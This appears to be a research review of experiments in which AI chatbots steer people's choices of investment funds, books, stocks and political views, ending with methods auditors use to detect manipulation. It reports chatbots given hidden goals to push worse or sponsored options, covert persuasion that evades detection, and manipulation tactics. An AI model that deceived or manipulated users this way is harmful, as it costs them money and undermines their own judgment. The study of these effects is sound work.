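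Of the investors who chose alone, 63.7% picked the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Few investors sent the chatbot more than three messages, and the most common number was one.

The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund with each kind of adviser.

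| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Ordinary people on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional advisers on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

### Disclosing the bank's interest

In the treatment shown in the second row, the experimenters presented the same chatbot as a service of the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it.

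Greubel and colleagues had predicted that the disclosure would make people more skeptical and weaken the chatbot's influence in both directions, but it didn't. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one was only 0.8 percentage points higher with the disclosure than without it. Even a protective effect of about nine points, the most the margin of error allows, would leave most of the damage in place.

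The disclosure was vague, however. An investor who learns that her bank favors a fund still doesn't know whether that fund is right for her, and in this experiment it was about half the time. The disclosure gives her a reason to check the advice without giving her a new way to do it. The experiment didn't test intent disclosure, which would be more specific because it would tell her which fund the chatbot had been set up to sell.

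### Advisers on commission

Human sellers have conflicts of interest too, so a chatbot's influence should be compared with theirs. In a third treatment, 600 investors chatted with other participants who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. Investors knew about the bonus, as they did with the bank's chatbot.

These advisers changed many choices, but fewer than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 9.9 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and the share choosing the worse fund by 13.6 points when it promoted that one.

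Ordinary people may be poor salespeople, and many of those who gave advice probably found the funds as hard to compare as the investors did. Greubel and colleagues therefore added a smaller treatment in which 200 people who reported working as financial advisers gave the advice. They came closer to matching the chatbots' persuasiveness, especially when promoting the worse fund, where the remaining difference could be due to chance. When they promoted the better fund, the chatbots led by 6.4 points, but the evidence for that lead was weak. There is fairly good evidence that GPT-5 mini was more persuasive than amateurs, but its advantage over professionals is uncertain.

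The professionals also did not appear more scrupulous than the amateurs. They got more investors to choose the worse fund, though again the difference was only weakly significant. Choosing the worse fund cost investors very little in this experiment, and people might hesitate more to recommend it if a client could lose her savings.

It is unclear why the chatbots were more persuasive. Greubel and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that chatbots and humans sent similar numbers of messages and made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbots discussed the funds' charges in 90.8% of conversations and the humans in 80.5%, but neither this nor differences in tone explained why the chatbots persuaded more.

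They then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive the adviser was in each conversation, from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for these ratings shrank the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, though the gap was 6.3 points in a version that also adjusted for language style.

This explanation is partly circular because the same model wrote and graded the advice, and it may rate its own style more highly. Similar ratings from another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ease this concern, but a high persuasiveness score doesn't identify what made the advice persuasive. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and some may have trusted the AI more with arithmetic. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show people the same advice, labeled as coming from either a person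 or an AI.

### Who gained and who lost

The averages combine two very different groups. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the right fund without help, so advice could hurt this group much more than it could help. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, only about 48% of these investors chose correctly, compared with 70.5% when an ordinary person promoted it.

Among investors who put in less, only 28.1% chose the right fund on their own, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. That rose to 74.4% when a chatbot promoted the right fund, and to 85.6% when the chatbot came from the bank. An honest chatbot would therefore be very useful to this group.

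A result far below 50% suggests that people followed a rule that was wrong for them. Greubel and colleagues suspect that many picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. That is usually good practice with real index funds, where the advertised annual fee makes up most of the cost. In the experiment, the fund with the lower percentage fee was the right choice only for large investors.

Greubel and colleagues question whether financial literacy alone can protect people, because investors who did well on their own were still easy to mislead. Their data only partly support this. If many of the larger investors chose correctly by using the same rule of thumb, they never understood the comparison, and someone who can't say why her choice is correct is easier to talk out of it. People who had done the calculation might have resisted better. The experiment can't distinguish those who calculated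 from those who used the rule, although the larger investors did score higher on financial literacy.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a more ordinary purchase and tested what happens when a chatbot hides its sales pitch. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a Kindle book from a catalog of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book when they chose it, but because of practical problems the researchers later paid them its price instead.

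The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. One group used a search page that put the sponsored books first. The others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the simplest version, the chatbot put a sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. In another, it was told to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. A third version added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each one. In the last version, the chatbot was told to persuade people without letting them notice.

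Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
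| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When sponsored books came first on the search page, the share of people who picked one was not clearly different from that. Replacing search with a neutral chatbot added little. Nearly all the influence came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and all five models were about equally persuasive.

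The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error also includes a reduction of 12 points, so they may have helped somewhat, but the experiment rules out that they came close to cancelling the chatbot's influence. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with how the chatbot argued. The chatbot occasionally even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

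Most people who missed the persuasion didn't suspect any bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported bias, but this group identified the promoted books with 80% accuracy. Giving people a reason to look for bias would therefore probably help more than advice on how to spot it.

### How the chatbots sold, and what concealment cost them

Salvi and colleagues classified the chatbots' tactics by comparing their descriptions of sponsored and other books within the same conversation. The persuasive chatbot used superlatives and emotional language for almost every sponsored book. It was also much more likely to connect sponsored books to the reader's tastes, and its descriptions of them were 67 words longer. Demonstrably false claims were rare.

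The tactics most closely associated with sponsored choices were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them so flatly that a reader had no reason to be interested. Conversations with more personalization were also more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused people's choices. For instance, a hesitant reader might prompt more caveats and also be easier to persuade.

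If the pattern holds in finance, a review of only what an assistant says about the promoted fund would miss much of the steering. An assistant could describe that fund accurately and still steer users toward it by giving a competing fund a dull sentence and a warning. Each sentence might pass inspection on its own, so the reviewer has to compare how the assistant treats the two funds.

Concealment made the persuasion less effective as well as harder to detect. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly persuasive one increased sponsored choices by 34.4 points and the covert one by 13.8, about 60% less. Detection, measured against the same baseline, fell by almost the same proportion, from 14.3 points to 5.9. The covert chatbots were apparently harder to detect because they promoted products less forcefully, not because they used a more sophisticated kind of persuasion.

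The transcripts fit this interpretation. When told to be subtle, the models personalized less and described the other books more fully. Measured differences in tactics and language account for more than 90% of the gap between open and covert persuasion.

A company worried about its reputation might therefore choose covert persuasion, which earns less per customer but lowers the risk of being caught. The company would still get noticeably more sponsored choices than by placing ads first in a neutral list.

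### Whether people stood by their choice

Salvi and colleagues also checked whether participants valued the books they had chosen by letting them keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page.

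Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that the chatbots had produced real conviction, since most people who had kept their book still kept it. Five points is a small drop, but only about a third of participants had wanted the book to begin with, so roughly one in seven of that third changed their minds. If two thirds of people would trade a book worth $7.40 on average for a dollar, most participants can't have cared much which book they got.

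After the explanation, participants who had seen the warning and the labels changed their minds as often as those who hadn't. If the labels had already conveyed what the chatbot was doing, the explanation should have surprised them less.

The 61.2% figure measures steering rather than harm. The sponsored books were a random fifth of those on display, so they were on average no worse than the rest, and a reader steered toward a sponsored thriller may enjoy it as much as the novel she would have picked herself. The chatbot changed behavior less in the fund experiment than in the book experiment, but every investor it moved into the worse fund was certain to end up with less money.

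### Harmful options and psychological tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people a series of invented situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The situations were either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. In the financial situations, the harmful options were a product that looked like an online scam, one that went over budget, and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

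All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The neutral agent was told to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal and would score 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics taken from psychological research, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

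In the financial situations, people moved toward a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the plain manipulative agent and 59.6% with the one that had the list of tactics. For the neutral agent, the paper's results section gives 28.3%, but its abstract gives 35.8%. In the emotional situations, the rates were 42.3% and 41.5% with the manipulative agents and 12.8% with the neutral one. The hidden goal raised the rate by between 24 and 33 percentage points.

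Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics did not clearly make it more effective, but the study had fewer than 40 people per agent in each type of situation and could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Sabour and colleagues also found that, in the financial situations, 13% of people who met the agent without the tactics spontaneously mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who met the agent with them. So the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it much more effective.

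GPT-5 mini also sold funds without being given any sales tactics. A company can get its chatbot to steer customers with one sentence naming the product to promote. A rule against particular tactics would not cover that sentence, which is the most important part of the instructions.

The situations were hypothetical, and Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that they may not capture the complexity of real use. All three agents also had information about the participant's personality traits, so the study can't isolate the effect of that information. Doing so would require a comparison with agents that didn't have it.

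### Why the same ability prevents and causes mistakes

When an investor has two charges to compare and doesn't know how to combine them, whoever tells her which one matters will largely decide which fund she chooses. A chatbot can therefore steer her away from the wrong fund or into it.

For the funds in the first table, an assistant could tell the $50 saver that A costs only $1 per purchase, while B costs $4. That is true, and it is the main reason A is better for her. It is also true for the $200 saver, but she should ignore it because the final charge matters more at her level of saving. To notice this, she would have to weigh the two charges herself, and she came to the assistant because she couldn't do that.

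How much this ability helps customers depends on how often the provider's interest matches theirs. Across the two chatbot treatments combined, 88.6% of investors chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it and 34.8% when it promoted the other. At those rates, a chatbot would have to promote the better fund about 54% of the time for its customers to do as well as people without advice, and about 62% of the time for them to do as well as customers of the less persuasive amateur advisers.

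These thresholds assume that people wouldn't trust a chatbot less if it often gave bad advice. That may be realistic for funds, where customers rarely find out that the advice was bad.

Making chatbots less persuasive in general would therefore protect some people but leave others worse off. In the experiment, 36% of investors chose the wrong fund without advice, and most of them could have benefited from a persuasive adviser. It would be better to change what the chatbot is told to promote.

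The two uses of persuasion do differ in practice. An assistant that recommends the better fund can show the whole calculation, 47.04 against 45.54, and invite the customer to check it, while one that promotes the worse fund has to leave the calculation out or get it wrong. A customer who insists on seeing what she would end up with in both funds might therefore be much harder to mislead, just as asking for a comparison removed most models' preference for sponsored flights. Greubel and colleagues didn't test this with investors. Asking for such a comparison would not help someone choose a novel, and would be only limited help in deciding how much risk to take, since no calculation settles either question.

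### How far the results apply to real advice

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the fund experiment, the index grew by an average of 18% per period. At that rate, an investor who put in all 100 units lost about 22 units, or less than 6 pence, by choosing the wrong fund. Few people would do the calculation for so little money. With a pension at stake, many would presumably take longer or get a second opinion, so the 29.3-point drop is probably larger than a bank would see if it used the same chatbot for large investments.

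But the stakes also feel small in many real decisions about fees. Choosing the wrong fund in the experiment cost that investor about 2% of her final balance. A 2% difference looks just as negligible in a real savings plan, where it could amount to thousands of dollars by retirement. Greubel and colleagues also cite evidence that people spend their own money on products that are strictly worse than an available alternative. In India, insurance agents working on commission recommended life insurance policies of this kind, and US brokers have sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities when they earned more from it.

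The experiments also limited some ordinary defenses against persuasion. Investors in the advice treatments had to talk to the adviser, while a real customer can ignore a chatbot she distrusts. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, which discouraged them from reading independent reviews. A real shopper who checks one other source might escape much of the chatbot's influence.

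There are other reasons the chatbots were probably less effective than a commercial system could be. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the models often had to promote one that didn't suit the reader, whereas an advertiser would pay to reach readers who were likely to be interested. The models also had little information about the people they were talking to. GPT-5 mini had the investor's amount but no bank records or earlier conversations. The companies behind these models have also released stronger ones since.

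All three studies took place in a single session, so they don't show whether customers would trust an assistant more or less after months of use. A customer might notice that her bank's assistant keeps recommending the bank's own products and start to discount its advice. Or she might come to trust it more because it has been reliable about budgets and bills, and extend that trust to its advice about funds.

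Google DeepMind (2026) found that an AI system's success at manipulating people in one domain didn't predict its success in another. The 61.2% figure for books is therefore a poor forecast for funds or medical treatments, and the fund results are a better guide for investing.

The experimenters also wrote the instruction to promote a product themselves, so their results show how much effect such an instruction can have, but not how many companies give one. A provider that never gives one may still train its assistant on sales and get much the same behavior. An assistant can also go wrong because of the documents it retrieves. *The Illusion of Choice* combined planted false sources with instructions to present the retrieved evidence misleadingly, in an artificial task with known right answers. People's accuracy fell by as much as 50 points. The accuracy of AI agents deciding on a person's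 behalf fell by up to 28 points, so handing the decision to another AI would be only a partial defense.

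## What personalization adds to advice and persuasion

The chatbots that sold funds and books had very little information about their customers but still changed many of their choices. To find out what more information adds, researchers have to compare two versions of the same adviser that argue for the same thing, one with a profile of the user and one without.

The version without a profile also gets information about users from what they say. If a user says she worries about fees, the chatbot can use that in its next reply. Most of these experiments therefore measure what a profile adds to a chatbot that can already tailor its replies to the conversation.

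### Three stocks and no right answer

Rahman and colleagues made this comparison with 240 US adults who had invested before. Each participant ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes, and ranked them again. The companies were real, but the researchers hid their names and gave participants arguments for and against investing in each one. All six orders appeared among the first rankings, so there was no obvious favorite.

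The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it, regardless of what the participant thought, and presented the ranking as its own judgment. It used the same six steps and the same evidence with everyone. For half the participants, it also matched its style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. Independently of this, half the participants got context-based personalization. In those conversations, the AI also knew what the participant valued, and every reply had to connect the argument to a fact about the participant's life, such as their job, income or age.

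This design produced four groups of 60. The table shows the share of each group that changed their ranking.

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Without style matching | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| With style matching | 43.3% | 63.3% |

Across both rows, context raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. About a quarter changed their ranking after talking to an AI that used neither kind of personalization. Some of them might have done so without the conversation, but no group ranked the stocks twice without one to test this.

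Context also moved people closer to the AI's ranking of the stocks. To measure this, Rahman and colleagues added up how many places each stock was from its position in the AI's ranking. If the AI ranks three stocks A, B, C and a person ranks them B, A, C, two stocks are one place off and the distance is 2. On average, the conversation reduced the distance by 0.98 without context and by 1.48 with it. Context roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04), which would raise a 50% chance to 67%. The 95% interval runs from 1.23 to 3.38, so the true effect could be fairly small or very large.

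Style matching had no reliable effect on choices. More people changed their ranking with it (53.3% versus 40.8%), but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. People also did not move any closer to the AI's ranking. The style changes were subtler than the personal facts, so stronger style matching might have more effect.

Participants in the same experiment also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each company. The conversation shifted these ratings toward the AI's top pick and away from its bottom one by 27.4 points without context and 27.6 with it. Context changed how people ranked the companies, but not how likely they said they were to invest in them. Since nobody invested real money, it is unclear whether the rankings or the ratings would better predict a purchase.

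### Why a choice can shift while trust does not

Participants also rated the AI's response quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, competence and morals, and how willing they would be to use it again. Rahman and colleagues detected no effect of personalization on any of these seven ratings. The average rating for correctness, for example, was 5.38 out of 7 without context and 5.42 with it. An exploratory analysis suggests that context had at most a modest effect on six of the ratings, but the result for likeability was inconclusive.

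Personalized advice can change which stock a person chooses without changing how she rates the adviser. Suppose a 30-year-old is torn between a steady company and a fast-growing one, and the AI points out that she won't need the money for 35 years. Growth now counts for more in her decision, so she may change her choice, especially if it was close. But she has learned nothing new about whether the AI is competent or honest, so she has no reason to rate it differently.

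Her long horizon is a good reason to accept more risk. But the AI in the experiment had to use such facts to support whichever ranking it was assigned. If it had been assigned the opposite ranking, it could have told her that someone with 35 years to wait needs a company that will still be around. She would hear only one of these arguments, though both sound sensible.

With context, participants were much more likely to say that the AI had tailored its advice to them, and their average rating of its influence on their decision rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. They were therefore at least partly aware of the influence, although they didn't know that the researchers had assigned the ranking in advance.

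People can move toward advice they doubt. Those who began furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest toward it, yet they judged it less correct than others did. They moved further partly because they had more room to move, but they closed about the same fraction of the initial gap as people who had disagreed less.

More effective messages can also get lower ratings. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked to charity chatbots with different personalities. People rated the pessimistic chatbots as less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them, but tended to donate more.

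### Small gains in political persuasion

The largest experiments on personalization concern politics, and they found much smaller effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

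The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the argument. They gave the model the participant's opinion and reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. A typical conversation moved people by about nine points, so personalization accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect.

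Other changes increased persuasion more than personalization did. A model told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from large amounts of text, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

These gains often came with less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. People seem to have been persuaded by the number of relevant-sounding claims, which a model can produce without knowing anything about the listener. The false claims probably weren't the cause, since a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive.

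*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with written messages. GPT-4 wrote messages using one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, education and party. These moved opinion by 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 for a message written for everyone, a difference that could be due to chance. Using more facts didn't help. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person moved opinion by only 3.12 points, significantly less than the general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

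### Ads matched to personality, and debates with a profile

The results most favorable to personalization come from advertising. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write ads and appeals for different kinds of people, such as an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across 33 tests, 30 results favored the message matched to the recipient, and 20 were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

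Many of these tests asked people which of two opposite ads they preferred. An extravert who prefers the extraverted ad may like it more than an ordinary one, or may just dislike the ad written for introverts. The second explanation is plausible because wrongly tailored political messages did poorly. In a stricter test, each person saw only one iPhone ad and one political speech. The matched versions still got better ratings, but they didn't make people significantly more willing to spend money.

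Matz and colleagues' last study is the most useful here because it compared personalized ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had. Those who first saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, though the margin of error put the difference anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that. Personalization had no significant effect on what people said they would pay for Nike sneakers. An ad for a trip can be tailored more than an ad for a shoe, since it can promise one person nightlife and another a free afternoon. Both results are based on what people said they would pay, not what they paid.

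In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people argue an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with debating a human who lacked this information, debating GPT-4 with it raised by 81% the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent. Debating GPT-4 without it raised those odds by 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without it.

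Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally concluded that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive (P = 0.04). Their *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a margin of error from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (P = 0.07). This is still compatible with a large benefit, but the experiment was too small to establish one. The experiment does show that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human debaters, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

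### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the AI knew | Compared with | Gain from personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Life circumstances and values | Same AI without them | 24 points more people changed their ranking |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons, demographics | Same AI without them | 0.43 points on a 100-point scale |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts, mostly demographic | General message | None detected |
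| Matz and colleagues | Usually one psychological trait | Opposite or generic message | 20 of 33 tests significant |
| Salvi and colleagues (debates) | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without them | Uncertain |

Studies may have found little gain from personalization because the profiles they used were poor. Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain because they used simple demographics instead of psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that party, race and age strongly shape political opinion, and that campaigns have this data. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), which describes Teeny and Matz's later work, also says that demographics may be too broad to be very useful. But the 2025 political experiments gave models people's own explanations of their opinions, a rich source, and the gain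 was still tiny.

How relevant the facts are to the decision probably matters more. A person's age and income bear directly on how much investment risk she should take, but give her little reason to favor or oppose sanctions on China. An AI that mentions her age when discussing shares can change which considerations seem important, but one that mentions it when discussing foreign policy may only seem to be stereotyping her.

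The tasks also differed in how firmly people held their views. Rahman and colleagues' participants had just learned about three anonymous companies, while people often already have opinions about politics. The outcome measure matters too, because a small persuasive effect can reverse how someone ranks two nearly equal stocks but would barely register on a 100-point scale.

An experiment with 240 people can reliably detect only fairly large effects, so the effects it detects tend to be overestimated. Personalization probably adds little to political arguments on average, and more when personal facts are relevant to a close choice. The second claim rests mainly on one experiment with hypothetical stakes, and the 24-point figure may well shrink in a replication.

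### Eight weeks of covert argument

One fear is that a familiar assistant might change people's minds slowly, with a remark here and there. A single conversation can't test this, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used the service for four weeks before the experiment began. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences.

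For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

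The covert chatbot had few chances to argue because it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers updated the service with an economics story and suggested topics. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. This is evidence against the idea that the effects of small remarks simply add up. A later, unplanned analysis found a somewhat larger effect among people who had an opening in the last day before the survey, which suggests that any effect of the remarks may fade quickly. However, these people weren't a random group.

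Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted and used it about as much as other users did theirs. Their opinions hardly changed, whereas in the stock experiment participants' choices changed but their ratings didn't.

These results should reduce fears that a company could shift its users' politics by changing one hidden instruction. They don't rule out larger effects from a more forceful campaign or a model trained specifically to persuade. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election.

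The findings on voters are much weaker evidence about purchases. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a chance to persuade, but someone who asks which fund to buy offers that chance immediately. She may have no opinion about the funds, while the voters already had a position for the chatbot to argue against. A sales message also needs to work only until she clicks "buy". If she sets up a monthly payment, the money will keep going into the fund even if the influence fades by the next day. In the sponsored-book experiment, where everyone had come to choose a book, covert persuasion raised sponsored choices by 13.8 points in one conversation.

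### When tailored advice helps

Good advice depends on some personal facts, such as how much each investor in the two-fund experiment was investing. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied the advice people would get from AI over a lifetime. They asked a representative sample of adults to write prompts asking an AI how much to spend and how to invest. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers then simulated people from age 22 to 90 with different incomes, savings and jobs, and with random setbacks. At each stage, they fed prompts from real people in similar situations into GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash and turned the answers into financial decisions.

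People who followed the models' advice would save more than people actually do and put more money in diversified stock funds, with less in stocks later in life. This is close to what standard economic theory recommends. Nearly everyone over 30 would build up a sizable reserve, according to MIT Sloan. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice, which many wouldn't. The models also had no instruction to sell anything.

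The benefits were unequal. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that prompts written by women and by people with lower financial literacy led to less wealth. Some of this gap may be appropriate, since a person who says she hates losing money should get a more cautious plan. But Choukmhane and colleagues found that only two thirds of the gender difference in how much GPT-5.2 recommended putting into stocks came from what men and women wrote. The remaining third appeared when the researchers attached a different gender label to the same prompt. In those cases, the model was personalizing its advice by gender alone, and a user would have no way to notice.

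The quality of the advice also depends on the question. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several models to recommend stocks every day. The recommended portfolios were undiversified, consisted mainly of companies getting a lot of media attention, and didn't reliably beat comparable investments. A beginner may therefore get sensible advice about saving for retirement but much worse advice from the same assistant about which shares to buy. An assistant linked to her accounts could make up for a vague prompt by looking up her debts and savings, but it would also have to question whether she should be picking shares at all.

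### Who is most susceptible

The evidence about which people are easiest to influence is mostly exploratory. Rahman and colleagues compared 152 people who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less experienced group felt more influenced by the AI and gained more confidence from talking to it. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% versus 38.6%), but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The more experienced group rated the AI's morals more highly, even though they changed their rankings less often.

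Inexperience didn't clearly make people more responsive to personalization itself, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Beginners seem to have been easier to persuade with or without it. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, people aged 46 and over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, while gender, education and political engagement made no significant difference. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among people who trusted their chatbot service, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

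In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants' starting positions predicted changes in their rankings better than either form of personalization did. A provider can often learn a user's starting position without building a psychological profile. An assistant linked to a brokerage account can access its user's current holdings, and many users will say which investment they are leaning toward when they ask for advice.

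## How auditors can detect manipulation

Complaints and ratings can show that a bank's assistant manipulates customers only if those customers notice that something went wrong. A bank would probably start with them because it already has them. But the woman who bought Fund A never sees what Fund B would have paid her, so she knows of no reason to complain, and most readers in the sponsored-book experiment never noticed the sales pitch.

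Users can give higher ratings to conversations that put their autonomy at risk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users had already judged or acted against their values, and many of those users said they regretted it. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore help auditors find conversations that users regret, but not ones that left users with false beliefs they still hold.

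Complaints can still tell an auditor where to look. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the advice is honest.

### Counting tactics and testing them on people

An auditor can measure how often a system uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far it changes what people believe or do (its efficacy). In an evaluation for Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured both for the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

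In the finance studies, 3,309 people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favored one fund. The others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of them and to avoid invented facts and deception with the other half. Everyone then divided the money again, and could stake a small bonus on their choice or ask for a professional adviser.

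| Finance outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund, among people who had favored the other | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Moved much further toward the promoted fund, among everyone else | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Staked bonus money | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |

The odds of switching funds were 3.4 times as high with Gemini as with the cards when Gemini had instructions to manipulate (95% interval 2.6 to 4.5), and 3.1 times as high when it had only the goal. The differences in the last row could be due to chance.

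These effects are large, but the cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows only what a conversation adds to biased reading material, not what biased advice does compared with none. Some of Gemini's influence may also have been rational persuasion, because it could answer questions about the funds. The finance cards were unusually weak, strengthening the views of only 16.8% of the people whose existing view they supported, compared with 46.8% in public policy and 57.7% in health. Neither fund was the wrong choice, so people who switched weren't necessarily worse off.

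In public policy, the odds of switching sides roughly doubled with either version of Gemini. In health, Gemini with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had.

Results also differed by country, so an auditor can't assume that a result from the UK will hold in India. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, for example, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to commit to an action or spend money. These comparisons pool people who talked to Gemini with people who only read cards, so they don't show that one country's people are easier for an AI to manipulate.

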